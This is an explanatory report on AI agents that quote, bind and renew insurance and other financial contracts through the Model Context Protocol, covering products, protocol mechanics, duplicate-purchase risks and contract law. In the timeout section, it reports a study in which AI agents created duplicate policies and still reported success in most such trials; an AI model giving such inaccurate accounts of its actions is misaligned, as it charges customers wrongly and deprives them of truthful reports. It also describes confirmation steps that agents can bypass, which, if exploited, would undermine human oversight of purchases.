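# AI agents that buy, change and renew insurance and other financial contracts: oversight and compliance

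## Insurance contracts, AI agents, and what agents may do today

An insurance policy is a contract in which the customer pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. People have long made, changed and ended these contracts themselves, or had a licensed salesperson do it. Since 2025, a growing number of companies have let AI agents do some of this work. An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or company, called its principal. Many of the new systems use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and use tools that other systems offer.

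AI agents vary widely in what they can do. Many only fetch a price. A few can put a policy in force and take payment for it, and some vendors also advertise changes and renewals. The difference matters because an insurance mistake can stay hidden for years. A homeowner notices a wrong price on the next bill but may not discover that the cover is wrong until the basement floods.

### The life of a policy

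The steps below are the usual ones for a home or car policy in the United States. Details vary by state and by contract.

| Step | What happens | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The customer states facts about the risk, such as the age of the roof and past claims | The insurer may rely on the answers, and a serious misstatement can cost the customer the cover |
| Quote | The insurer names a price for stated cover, on the stated facts | No cover yet; the insurer can usually reprice if the facts turn out different |
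| Bind | The insurer, or someone with its authority, puts the cover in force | The insurer is on risk, even if no policy document exists yet |
| Issue | The insurer sends the policy document | The document's wording sets out what the insurer covers |
| Endorsement | The parties change a policy already in force | The contract changes from a set date, and often the premium with it |
| Renewal | The insurer offers another term, and the customer accepts, frequently just by paying | Cover continues for the new term, on the new terms |
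| Cancellation | One side ends the policy early | Cover stops on a set date; state law limits when and how an insurer may do this |
| Claim | The customer reports a loss and asks for payment | The insurer must look into the loss and pay what the policy covers |

A quote is "bindable" if the insurer is ready to put it in force on request. The customer still has no cover until someone makes that request and the insurer accepts it. Vendors and the trade press often don't make this distinction clear.

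A buyer may also have work to do between getting a quote and binding the policy. In *Protect Your Home & Peace of Mind*, the American home insurer Kin describes an online quote, which usually takes under three minutes, followed by a self-inspection of the house and then binding. Kin says more than 70% of homeowners finish the inspection online in 10 to 15 minutes, and half of its binds are completed the same day. An AI agent can fill in the quote form, but the inspection is harder to delegate because somebody has to look at the house.

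The insurer carries the risk, and its underwriters decide which houses to accept and at what price, either directly or through rules they have written into software. The customer supplies the facts and pays. They often deal through a producer, the American term for a licensed human or firm that sells insurance. Producers include insurance agents, who usually represent one or more insurers, and brokers, who usually represent the customer. An insurer may give a producer authority to bind cover on the spot. Allstate, one of the largest American home and car insurers, gets its new personal business in roughly equal parts from insurance agents who sell only for Allstate, independent insurance agents, and direct sales, according to Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*. Analysts at BofA Global Research, cited in Insurance Journal's *Plymouth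 Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (2026), estimate that independent American agencies earned over $100 billion in commissions and fees in 2025. They think AI endangers at least $15 billion of that, the part that comes from simple business.

### A homeowner in Massachusetts

For example, a homeowner in Massachusetts has a home policy coming up for renewal. She tells the assistant on her phone to renew or replace it for at most $2,400 a year, with a deductible of at most $1,000 and water-backup cover. The deductible is the part of each loss that she pays herself. Water-backup cover pays for damage when a sewer or drain backs up into the house. Standard home policies usually exclude this damage, and insurers sell the cover as an add-on called an endorsement.

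Her instruction leaves much undecided. Renewing takes one step with her present insurer, but replacing the policy takes at least two, binding a new policy and ending the old one. If the new policy starts after the old one ends, the house is uninsured in between. She has capped the price but not set how much the insurer would pay to rebuild the house, so an assistant could stay within all her limits and still buy her a policy with less cover. A new insurer will also ask questions about the house that she may never have answered for the assistant.

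### Whom the AI agent acts for

The homeowner's assistant is a personal agent, an AI agent that acts for the customer. Several insurance companies have already had to take a position on Muse, a personal agent that Meta offers to consumers. Insurify (2026), an online insurance marketplace, blocked Muse, and a week later, on 30 September, Kin (2026) announced that Muse could shop on its website.

Insurers and brokers also run their own AI agents to sell policies and serve customers, and the company is then the principal. Hemenway reports that Allstate plans to launch a "personal agentic assistant" early in 2027 for customers who would rather not phone an insurance agent or use the website. Allstate will run it, and the chief executive, Tom Wilson, presented it to analysts as a way to bring in customers. Despite its name, it is a sales agent unless Allstate takes on a duty to put the customer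 first, even if it gives helpful advice about what cover a household needs. Allstate also says it will work with outside assistants such as Muse, so the homeowner's personal agent could one day arrange a policy with Allstate's sales agent while no human follows the conversation.

A staff assistant works for an employee inside an insurer's or broker's own systems. Socotra, which sells the core software insurers use to administer their policies, offers an MCP server for such assistants and says that connecting Claude or the coding tool Cursor takes ten minutes. The company promises that the system will log every AI action, check it against permissions and include "human-in-the-loop checkpoints". It does not specify which actions trigger a checkpoint. That is probably the most important detail for a policyholder, because it determines whether the assistant can issue an endorsement itself or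 only draft one for a clerk to approve.

Insurance apps inside ChatGPT fit none of these descriptions neatly. OpenAI runs the model, the customer holds the account, and the insurer supplies the tools and the prices. When the homeowner asks ChatGPT whether a quote is good value, she is likely to treat the answer as advice from her own assistant, even though ChatGPT may have a price from only one seller.

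### Systems that stop at a quote

Most of the products live in late 2026 handled only the early steps of buying insurance. *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that OpenAI approved the first app by an insurance provider, the Spanish digital insurer Tuio, in February 2026, and that a dozen more were waiting. Liberty Mutual followed with an app for car-insurance quotes, at first in seven American states. The research firm Evident, in a report quoted by Insurance Journal, counted Liberty Mutual among the early movers but called the channel unproven.

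The app that matters most for the Massachusetts homeowner comes from Plymouth Rock, a Boston insurer. On 30 July 2026 Plymouth Rock (2026) announced home insurance quotes in ChatGPT for all six states where it operates, including hers. The press release describes quoting throughout and mentions neither binding nor payment, so the safe reading is that the app stops at a price. The release also carries the standard warning that actual cover depends on the policy as issued. Several accounts of the launch suggest that the app does more. The subheading of Recamara (2026), *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice*, says homeowners can "bind" a quote without speaking to a producer, but the article describes getting a quote, at one point a "bindable" one. Plymouth Rock itself wrote to a Massachusetts trade site about policies "sold through ChatGPT", a phrase that appears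 in Agency Checklists' *Plymouth Rock Unveils New Home Insurance Quoting Tool on ChatGPT* (2026) and could easily mean sales that begin with a quote in the chat.

A screenshot that Agency Checklists published shows what the homeowner's assistant would have to work with. The app offers a sample customer three levels of cover, at $139, $175 and $218 a month. These come to $1,668, $2,100 and $2,616 a year, so the homeowner's $2,400 limit rules out the top level, assuming no further fees. The assistant would then have to read the list of coverages beside the prices to check whether either cheaper level has a deductible of $1,000 or less and includes water backup.

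On 23 October 2026, Kin (2026) announced that it was the first American home insurer to enable WebMCP, which lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent that visits it. The stated purpose was quoting, and *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) describes ChatGPT getting a quote on a homeowner's behalf.

Some tools stop before a firm quote. The online broker Mylo offers MCP tools that take a few facts about a house and return a low and a high monthly premium, plus a prefilled link for continuing. The year of the last roof update is optional, and if the AI agent leaves it out, the tool uses the year the house was built. This default is harmless in an estimate but could cause harm if it were carried into an application.

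### Systems that hand over to a checkout

The next group takes the customer to the point of purchase and then passes her to a website or a licensed firm. Insurify's ChatGPT plugin is the best-documented American case. Its first version appeared in February 2026 and gave estimates. The later version asks about the driver, the car and the cover wanted, then shows real-time quotes from several insurers in the chat. Depending on the insurer, the shopper buys on the insurer's site or through Insurify's agency. At launch, this version worked in 11 states, not including Massachusetts.

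In *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (20 August 2026), a reviewer for the personal-finance site Market Realist reports getting quotes inside ChatGPT without visiting Insurify's website or giving a phone number, then going to the chosen insurer to bind a policy. The review is useful because an outsider went through the whole process, but it covers one person's purchase of one car insurance policy and gives neither the price nor the insurer. It also doesn't say whether the prefilled answers were correct when they reached the insurer, which is what an auditor would most want to know. The article states without qualification that AI models cannot bind policies on their own. That was a fair description of the consumer apps it covered, but it was already too broad for the industry as a whole.

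Insurify reports that traffic from ChatGPT grew 151% in the six months after February, and that revenue from those visitors grew 212%. These are the company's own figures, and it does not give the absolute numbers behind them. Its more informative estimate is that 5.7% of new customers in the first half of 2026 discovered it through ChatGPT and other AI conversations, a share that is still small but up sharply from 0.15% a year before.

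Other handovers are similar. Ageas launched car insurance quotes in ChatGPT for its British brand esure in October 2026, and customers click through to the esure website to complete the purchase or adjust the cover (Simms, 2026, *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*). Simply Business gives small firms indicative prices in ChatGPT and passes them to its own platform. The description of an app from Nsure, a Florida marketplace, again overstates what the product does. Coverager's *Nsure launches ChatGPT app for home insurance quotes* first describes an app for comparing and purchasing home insurance, then says that the purchase continues on Nsure's website. The French broker APRIL may go further. Rosanes reports that customers of its APRIL Moto app can complete a purchase "within the same flow". The customer still completes the purchase, but it is unclear whether payment takes place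 in the chat or on a linked page.

A handover works as a control only if a person reaches the insurer's own screens, reads or at least scrolls past the disclosures, and presses the button. Personal agents that can operate a browser can follow the link too, and the marketplaces are starting to admit them. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported on 3 December that Insurify and The Zebra, another comparison site, had both opened their marketplaces to personal agents. Some customers seem to want this. In PYMNTS's own research, 49% of interested consumers would let an AI assistant handle both routine purchases and large ones that take research, but this figure excludes people who weren't already interested, so it is weak evidence about the general public.

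### Systems that bind and take payment

The first and broadest claim came from Sure, an insurance software company. In June 2025 it announced an MCP connection through which AI agents could quote, bind and service policies "without human intervention". The announcement, which appears in FF News' *Sure Launches Insurance Industry's First Model Context Protocol (MCP) Capability*, also covers policy changes and the opening of claims. It limits binding to "predetermined parameters" but doesn't explain who sets them or what they typically contain. Sure offered the connection to business clients and developers, so consumers would use it only through another company's product.

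In its announcement, Sure also says that unnamed test partners cut the time from quote to bind by 95% and customer-service response times by 80%. These are the vendor's figures, and Sure does not disclose the number of partners or policies, the type of insurance or the original times. A 95% cut could mean going from 20 minutes to one minute or from 20 days to one day. Even a well-measured cut would not clearly be good news by itself, because the time between quote and bind includes the time a customer spends thinking it over. A system could reach 95% by sparing people some retyping, or by removing the pause when they might have noticed that the water-backup cover was gone. Data on errors and early cancellations would help distinguish these cases, but the announcement includes neither.

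Buddy, which has run insurance transactions on its platform since 2018, explains more clearly how its system divides the work. Insurers and distributors load their products into its ION Engine, which turns each policy into structured data. An AI tool that connects through Buddy MCP can ask questions about the policy document, get a quote, bind the policy and process the payment. The language model handles the conversation, while the engine applies the rating and eligibility rules by fixed steps. This should stop the model from inventing a price, but it doesn't stop the model from giving the engine wrong information, such as the wrong roof age. Buddy says the engine also manages endorsements and renewals, but it doesn't list either among the things a connected AI tool can do, so AI agents may not be able to renew policies this way today.

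Buddy MCP was still in early access in December 2026, for insurers, distribution partners and managing general agents (firms to which insurers delegate underwriting). Some early partners use it in customer-facing AI products. Others keep a human insurance agent in the transaction and finish at an ordinary digital checkout, so the technology's group depends on who installs it. The capability is much better documented than its use, since neither Buddy nor Sure says how many policies AI agents have bound.

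ACORD Solutions Group, part of the organisation that sets the insurance industry's data standards, provides tools for trade between companies. *Insurance Industry Is Now Agentic AI-Ready with MCP Architecture* (ACORD Solutions Group, 2026) describes how it added MCP to its data-exchange products in May 2026. The workflows run from a first indication of interest through quote, firm order (the broker's instruction to go ahead on the quoted terms), binding and endorsement to claims and settlement. In its example of a broker's AI agent placing a risk, the agent moves "bind-ready data" between the two sides. Nearly everything around the decision is automated, but a human underwriter must still authorise binding. This design is more cautious than Sure's, and the risks it handles are often larger and less standard.

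Lemonade, a digital insurer that sells home cover among other lines, listed native support for personal agents as "coming soon" in its results of 5 November 2026 (Lemonade, 2026).

The homeowner in Massachusetts can do less with her assistant than the announcements suggest. It can get her a quote from Plymouth Rock. Insurify's plugin quotes only car insurance, and not in her state. Coverage Cat's *AI Insurance Search and Agent API* invites personal agents to shop for umbrella insurance, which is extra liability cover on top of home and car policies, but the brokerage behind it serves five other states. Buddy and Sure have tools for binding policies, but she could reach them only through an insurer or broker that had built on them. She will probably still complete the purchase herself unless her own insurer has done so or her assistant can use an ordinary website.

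### Brokerage orders and loans

AI agents can use the same protocol for other financial contracts. Alpaca, an American brokerage that caters to programmers, released an MCP server in 2025 that lets an AI agent place orders for stocks and options. An order needs far less information than an insurance application: a security, a quantity and perhaps a price limit. No underwriter reviews the customer's answers, and the trade may execute within seconds. The customer can sell afterwards, but only at the market price at that time, whereas a homeowner who cancels a policy early can usually get back at least part of the unused premium. A loan is more like insurance. The borrower states facts about income and debts, the lender decides whether to rely on them, and a false statement can cause trouble long after the borrower receives the money. An AI agent with access to a lender's tools could fill in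 and submit the application, but the borrower owes nothing until the lender has approved the loan and the borrower, or someone with authority to act for the borrower, has accepted its terms.

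## How the Model Context Protocol carries an instruction into an insurer's system

Suppose the Massachusetts homeowner's current insurer offers tools for quoting, binding and renewing policies, and her assistant can reach them through MCP. Her instruction passes through three pieces of software. The host is the application she uses, which runs the conversation with the language model. For each outside system, the host creates a client that connects only to that system. The insurer runs a server, which offers the tools and passes valid requests to the insurer's software.

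The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for permissions and consent. It also specifies that the full conversation stays in the host and that a server receives only the information it needs. This protects the homeowner's privacy but prevents the insurer from checking a request against her original words. If she set a limit of $2,400 and her assistant asks for a policy at $2,616, the insurer can't tell from the request that the price exceeds her limit.

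### From "renew my policy" to a new database entry

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. The insurer might offer `get_renewal_offer`, `request_quote`, `bind_policy` and `cancel_policy`.
2. The host gives the model these descriptions along with the homeowner's instruction. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. Nothing in the protocol ties the word "renew" to a particular tool, so a vague description can lead the model to the wrong one.
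3. The client sends the model's choice to the server as a `tools/call` request.
4. The server checks the inputs and the caller's permissions, then calls the insurer's policy administration system.
5. That system applies the insurer's rules and writes the new policy term to its database.
6. The server returns a result, such as a policy number, and the model reports it to the homeowner.

The database changes at step 5, but the homeowner hears about it only at step 6. A failure in between can leave her with a policy that her assistant has no record of.

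Steps 4 and 5 can involve a lot of work. *How Insurers Can Launch Agentic Quote and Buy Journeys* (Mendonça and Ahluwalia, 2026), written by two staff at Guidewire, which sells policy administration software to insurers, sets out a 12-step sequence for a single home quote. The software creates an account and a pending transaction, adds the house, sets up the coverages and then requests a price. Much of the data it enters doesn't come from the customer. The example configuration sets cover for other structures at 10% of the limit on the house, for belongings at 50% and for loss of use at 20%, which comes to $50,000, $250,000 and $100,000 on a house insured for $500,000. Another step fills in defaults for fields named `continuousInsurance` and `insuranceRefused`, which appear to record facts about the customer's insurance history.

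On the insurer's side, a second language model reads the incoming message and extracts values for the insurer's form. Fixed rules then set the price, as in Buddy's system, but two models may have handled the facts by then. The tools in this design only produce quotes. Mendonça and Ahluwalia advise insurers to start with quotes, without "the compliance complexity of bind and issue", and say the same kind of call can later handle binding and issuing too.

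Two other protocols are related to MCP. WebMCP, which Kin has enabled on its website, works through a browser that has the page open rather than through a separate MCP server. Agent2Agent carries messages between AI agents, so a personal agent can hand a whole task to an insurer's sales agent, which then decides what steps to take.

### A request to bind a policy

The request below is invented, but it follows the form of the protocol's 2026-07-28 revision. The assistant has found a quote of $2,100 a year that meets the homeowner's limits and is asking the insurer to bind it.

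```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: bind_policy

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "bind_policy",
    "arguments": {
      "quote_id": "Q-58213",
      "expected_premium_cents": 210000,
      "effective_date": "2027-01-15",
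      "idempotency_key": "7c1e-renewal-2027"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "HomeAssistant", "version": "3.1"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": { "form": {} }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The lines at the top are HTTP headers, sent before the message. `POST /mcp` sends the message to the server's address. `Content-Type` gives the format of the message, and `Accept` lists the formats the client can take in reply. The other three headers repeat the protocol version, the method and the tool name from the body.

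In the body, `jsonrpc` identifies the general message format that MCP uses, and `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. `method` marks the message as a tool call, and `name` specifies the tool.

The insurer defines all the fields under `arguments`. `quote_id` identifies a quote stored in its system, `expected_premium_cents` is the price the assistant received, and `effective_date` is the day cover should start. `idempotency_key` is a label unique to this purchase, which lets the insurer recognise a repeated request.

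`_meta` repeats the protocol version and gives the client's name, version and capabilities. This client can show its user a form. The client supplies its own name, so the insurer shouldn't treat the name as proof of who is calling. A real request to bind would normally also carry an access token linked to the homeowner's account. Whether she has given the assistant legal authority to buy the policy is a separate matter.

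### What changed in July 2026

Before this revision, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could give the client a session identifier to send with every later request. The revision removed both, so each request must carry everything the server needs to process it. In its announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team presented this mainly as a way to improve reliability and scale. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, and the copies don't need shared storage to track sessions.

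An insurer's server can therefore no longer rely on the connection to track which quote the customer is discussing. Instead, it returns an explicit handle, such as `Q-58213`, which the model passes back in the next call. The model must track which handle belongs to which quote. If it has one quote with water-backup cover and one without, and sends the wrong handle, the server will bind the wrong policy without returning an error.

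The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) advises a server with user accounts to check, on every call that includes a handle such as a quote number, that the caller may use it. Knowing a quote number then isn't enough to bind the quote. The server should also state how long the handle lasts and return a clear error once it has expired.

Many companies put a gateway in front of their servers to filter traffic. The headers in the example now let that gateway read the tool name without opening the message body. An insurer could let any registered client call `request_quote` but only approved ones call `bind_policy`. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject a request if its headers and body don't match. Otherwise a caller could label a bind request as a quote and get it past the gateway. The insurer can also have chosen inputs copied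 into headers, so a gateway could block any request with a premium above a fixed amount. The protocol allows this for whole numbers but not decimals, so the price in the example is in cents.

This filter works only if the tool names are specific. AI Insurance, which makes software for managing policies and claims, has documented a connector for Claude ahead of its release. Four of its seven tools together give access to every operation the user's role permits, and one of those four, `write_api`, makes the changes. According to AI Insurance, a user can ask Claude to add a note to a claim or to bind a prepared quote. Both requests would probably use `write_api`, so a gateway that checks only the tool name could not distinguish them.

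### Asking the homeowner to confirm

The insurer may want the homeowner's confirmation before it binds the policy. Under the revised protocol, the server responds to the first `bind_policy` call with a result marked `input_required`. The result contains a form where she might confirm a premium of $2,100, a $1,000 deductible, water-backup cover and a start date of 15 January. The first call ends there, without binding the policy. The host shows the form and collects an answer. The client then resends the original request under a new `id`, with the answer attached, and the server binds the policy.

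The server can also include a block of data called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat the returned data as if an attacker controlled it. If the data affects a business decision, the server must use a cryptographic check to detect tampering. The data should also identify the customer and the original request, and expire quickly. With these precautions, an assistant can't get approval for the $2,100 quote and use it to buy the $2,616 one. They don't stop an assistant from using the same approval twice, so an insurer that wants to limit each approval to one purchase must enforce that itself.

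A server must not send the form to a client that hasn't declared support for it. In that case, the insurer must either refuse to bind or bind without this confirmation. Even a client that supports forms may gather the answer "from the user or other sources", in the specification's words, so the `accept` message the insurer receives doesn't prove that a person saw the form.

The host can also ask for approval before it sends any call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations", using the word "SHOULD". In internet standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences, whereas MUST marks an absolute requirement. A host that lets its model bind policies without asking for approval can therefore still comply with the protocol. The wording also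 doesn't specify who the human is or how long that person has to object, so a stop button shown for two seconds would arguably satisfy it.

In AI Insurance's connector, Claude treats "a clear, specific request as confirmation to proceed", so if a clerk asks it to bind a particular quote, it may do so without asking the clerk to confirm. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, reports a related weakness. Once a user has approved a server, its operator can often change what the server does without asking for approval again.

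### Tool annotations

Hosts that ask for approval need a way to determine which tool calls require it. MCP lets the server attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Default | Accurate value for `bind_policy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding | True | Arguably false |
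| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | False | True only if the insurer has built protection against duplicates |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or parties | True | True if it contacts, say, an outside payment company |

By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations can change things, may do damage, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledge in a blog post that many servers omit annotations and that hosts vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

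The annotations are only hints because the server's developer writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them. A server could mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the maintainers required clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. For a firm guarantee, they recommend controls such as sandboxing or limits on network access.

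Honest annotations can also mislead, because none of the four indicates that a call creates a debt or a contract. Binding a policy adds a contract and destroys nothing, so an insurer could fairly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though the customer then owes $2,100. Cancelling a policy is plainly destructive. A host that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would check with the homeowner before cancelling her old policy but not before buying the new one.

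### How a timeout can produce two policies

Suppose the example request has no idempotency key and the insurer never checks whether it has already bound a quote. The assistant sends `bind_policy`, but the insurer's system is slow, and the client stops waiting after 60 seconds. The assistant looks up the homeowner's policies, finds no new one and sends the request again. The first request then creates a $2,100 policy, and the second creates another. The homeowner now has two policies on one house and may be charged $4,200, but her assistant reports only one successful purchase.

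In *Why MCP actions aren't as safe as you think*, a talk for MCP developers, Munjal (2026) explains that a timeout leaves the outcome of a request unknown and doesn't mean the request failed. The July revision makes this problem somewhat more pressing because it removes the option of resuming a broken reply and tells the client to send the request again under a new `id` (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The insurer therefore can't use the `id` to spot a repeat. The server must treat the closed connection as a cancellation, but the specification only says that it SHOULD stop work as soon as practical, and stopping doesn't undo a policy it has already bound.

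*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how AI agents handle such failures in 25,930 trials, using nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing and email but not insurance. When the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the stronger models checked before retrying and made a duplicate in 0.5% of trials. That rate rose to 56% when the first request was still in progress, and GPT-6 Astra, which did best in that situation, still made a duplicate in 25% of trials. The agent reported success in 90% of the trials that produced duplicates. The faults were introduced deliberately, so these rates don't measure how often double binding happens in practice.

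Li also proves that checking before a retry can't solve the problem by itself. If an assistant always finishes a purchase within ten minutes when its first request is lost, it must send a second request within those ten minutes. But if the first request isn't lost and will take an hour to go through, the assistant sees exactly the same thing for the first ten minutes. It therefore sends the second request, and both eventually succeed.

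An insurer can avoid this by publishing a firm limit on how long a request may take. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds in Li's simulation, software that waited two minutes before checking cut duplicates to 1%. But when delays ranged up to two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of trials. A tool for looking up policies can also increase duplicates if it doesn't show requests in progress. The stronger models made duplicates in about 30% of trials when they could check a record, but in only 13% when they couldn't, because they then usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the right answer, which a real call centre might not.

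An idempotency key offers better protection. The assistant's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with that attempt and every retry. The insurer saves the key and the new policy in one database transaction. If the key arrives again, the server returns the first policy's number without binding another policy. The server should save only the final result under the key, because if it saves a request for confirmation, it will answer every retry with that request. In Li's trials, accepting keys on every action that could cause a duplicate cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from AI agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

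The host's ordinary code, not the model, should therefore create and store the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which a software wrapper adds a key and checks the outcome before any retry. This reduced duplicates in simulated office tasks. The wrapper calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. If the host recalculated the key after the model had reworded an input, it would get a different one, so it is safer to save the original.

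The quote identifier also helps prevent a duplicate purchase. If the insurer allows only one policy per quote, a retry with a new key but the same `quote_id` returns the first policy. If the assistant requests a fresh quote after the timeout, checking the expected premium can catch the duplicate. Suppose the new price is $2,160 and the assistant sends the new quote's identifier with the old premium of $2,100. The server rejects the request because the premiums don't match. If the assistant updates the premium as well, or the price hasn't changed, the second purchase passes this check. The insurer should therefore also look for an existing policy on the same house for the same dates. The server should compare the deductible and other terms as well, because a matching price doesn't guarantee matching cover.

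None of this helps if the assistant abandons an unfinished request to one insurer and buys from another. The second insurer may not know about the first request, so the assistant has to find out what happened to it before buying elsewhere.

MCP has no standard field for an idempotency key. The NSA noted in May that the protocol doesn't directly enforce protection against repeated actions, and the July list of changes doesn't add any. The developer MarlzRana (2026) proposed such a field in March in *wip*, a draft code change that followed discussions in the protocol's financial-services group. A maintainer closed the draft because the specification would have to change first. Each insurer must therefore define its own key, and a personal agent that deals with ten insurers may have to handle ten versions.

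### What the protocol leaves to the insurer

In a talk reported by the AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, a speaker from the financial-data company Bloomberg said that MCP "doesn't give you out-of-the-box guardrails, correctness, governance, and production reliability". The middle column below applies only between programs that follow the specification.

| Matter | What the protocol provides | What the insurer must build |
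|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a request | A standard message format and a schema for each tool's inputs | Tools that state the deductible, add-on cover and dates clearly |
| Control by tool name | Headers that must match the message body | A separate tool for each kind of act, and rules on who may call it |
| Access | A duty on servers to control access, without a fixed set of permissions | Logins, roles and a check that the caller may use this quote or policy |
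| Link between calls | No sessions; servers may issue handles | Quote identifiers that expire and belong to one customer |
| Confirmation | A standard way to ask, if the client supports it | Rules on which acts need approval, and approvals that work only once |
| Risk labels | Four optional annotations that nobody verifies | Limits that hold even if the host ignores the annotations |
| Repeated requests | A new `id` for every retry, and no standard idempotency key | Stored keys, one policy per quote, checks on price and terms, and a search for overlapping cover |
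| Records | A recommendation that clients log tool use | Its own log of each request, answer and result |

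## When an AI agent's action makes a binding contract

A contract forms when one party accepts another's offer, which is a proposal that commits the party making it as soon as the other agrees. An insurer may issue a binder, a short-term contract that provides cover until the insurer issues the policy or declines the risk. A binder can be a single database entry, but it usually takes its terms from the standard policy form, so that entry can commit the insurer to forty pages of wording.

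### Which tool call puts the insurer on risk

The Massachusetts homeowner's assistant calls `request_quote`, gets a price of $2,100 and then calls `bind_policy`. American courts usually treat a customer's application as the offer, so the contract forms only when the insurer's system accepts the `bind_policy` request. But if the insurer has committed in advance to cover anyone who meets its rules, the bindable quote is the offer and the `bind_policy` call is the acceptance.

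An English court took the latter view in 2007, in a case about software that brokers used to place insurance. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment about cryptocurrency trades, describes how the software worked. Insurers set their criteria beforehand, and the software applied them without referring each risk back. Once a customer accepted a quote, the software generated a policy that bound the insurer, even if the insurer didn't yet know about it. The acceptance took effect when it reached the software company's system. Taxation's *Electronic risk* (2007) reports the case as a dispute over VAT, so no customer's claim depended on the answer, but the arrangement closely resembled an insurer's MCP server.

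Whether the quote or the `bind_policy` call is the offer matters if the insurer's system receives the call, then hangs, and the homeowner's kitchen burns that night. If the quote was an offer, she probably has cover, but if her assistant's call was the offer, nobody has accepted it. The insurer can remove most of this doubt by stating in the quote exactly what must happen before the insurer is bound. If its server asks for confirmation, the contract can't form before the assistant sends its answer in a second `bind_policy` call.

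Cover may also start after the contract forms. The assistant requested cover from 15 January 2027. If the insurer accepts on 20 December, the contract binds both sides from that day, but a claim for a fire on 10 January would still fall under the old policy.

### The argument that software cannot agree to anything

Some people doubt that a purchase like this can be a contract at all. Their argument runs as follows:

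1. A contract needs the assent of both parties.
2. A party assents only if it intends to accept those particular terms.
3. When an AI agent binds a policy that nobody has reviewed, no person has that intention.
4. The AI agent doesn't have it either, because software has no will of its own.
5. So nobody on that side has assented, and there is no contract.

Lawyers who think an AI agent's action can make a binding contract mostly accept that software has no will. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality" in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that readers would not infer that the systems had a will.

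Assent doesn't generally require an intention about the particular terms, because contract law mostly goes by what a party outwardly does. That is why people who sign insurance forms without reading them are usually bound by the wording. In *Quoine*, users learned only afterwards that two trading programs had made contracts for them, and on what terms. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that contracts had still been formed, because the users had chosen to trade that way. The homeowner likewise formed her intention earlier, when she told her assistant to buy a policy. *Contracting by Agent*, an analysis by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, makes the related point that a court can decide whether a purchase binds a person without deciding whether a machine has intent.

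An AI agent's unpredictability is a better reason for letting people out of some contracts than for denying that any were made. The case for denying them is stronger for a language model than for a trading program, because a programmer can work out what a fixed set of rules will do, while nobody can list in advance everything a language model might agree to. But an employer can't predict everything a human employee will agree to either, and is still bound by the contracts the employee has authority to make. And if unpredictability meant that no contract could arise, a homeowner whose AI assistant had bought her policy would find out after a fire that she had never been insured.

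### What the statutes provide

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which expressly applies to insurance, bars courts from denying effect to a contract solely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it. This protection applies only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", meaning that the law treats it as that person's own act. The Act leaves other law to decide when that is the case.

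According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a state can replace E-SIGN's rules by enacting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted. The Massachusetts version is *Chapter 110G*. UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer agreement from the circumstances. An insurer that publishes a `bind_policy` tool would find it hard to deny that it had agreed.

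Section 9 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999) attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". The official comment treats the acts of a person's electronic agent, which it calls a tool, as the person's own, and gives the example of a computer that orders goods when stock reaches a set level. If an agent buys insurance for a homeowner, the insurer can prove in any way that the purchase was her act, including by showing that a security procedure worked. An access token tied to her account would be good evidence, though she could rebut it with evidence that a hacker was responsible.

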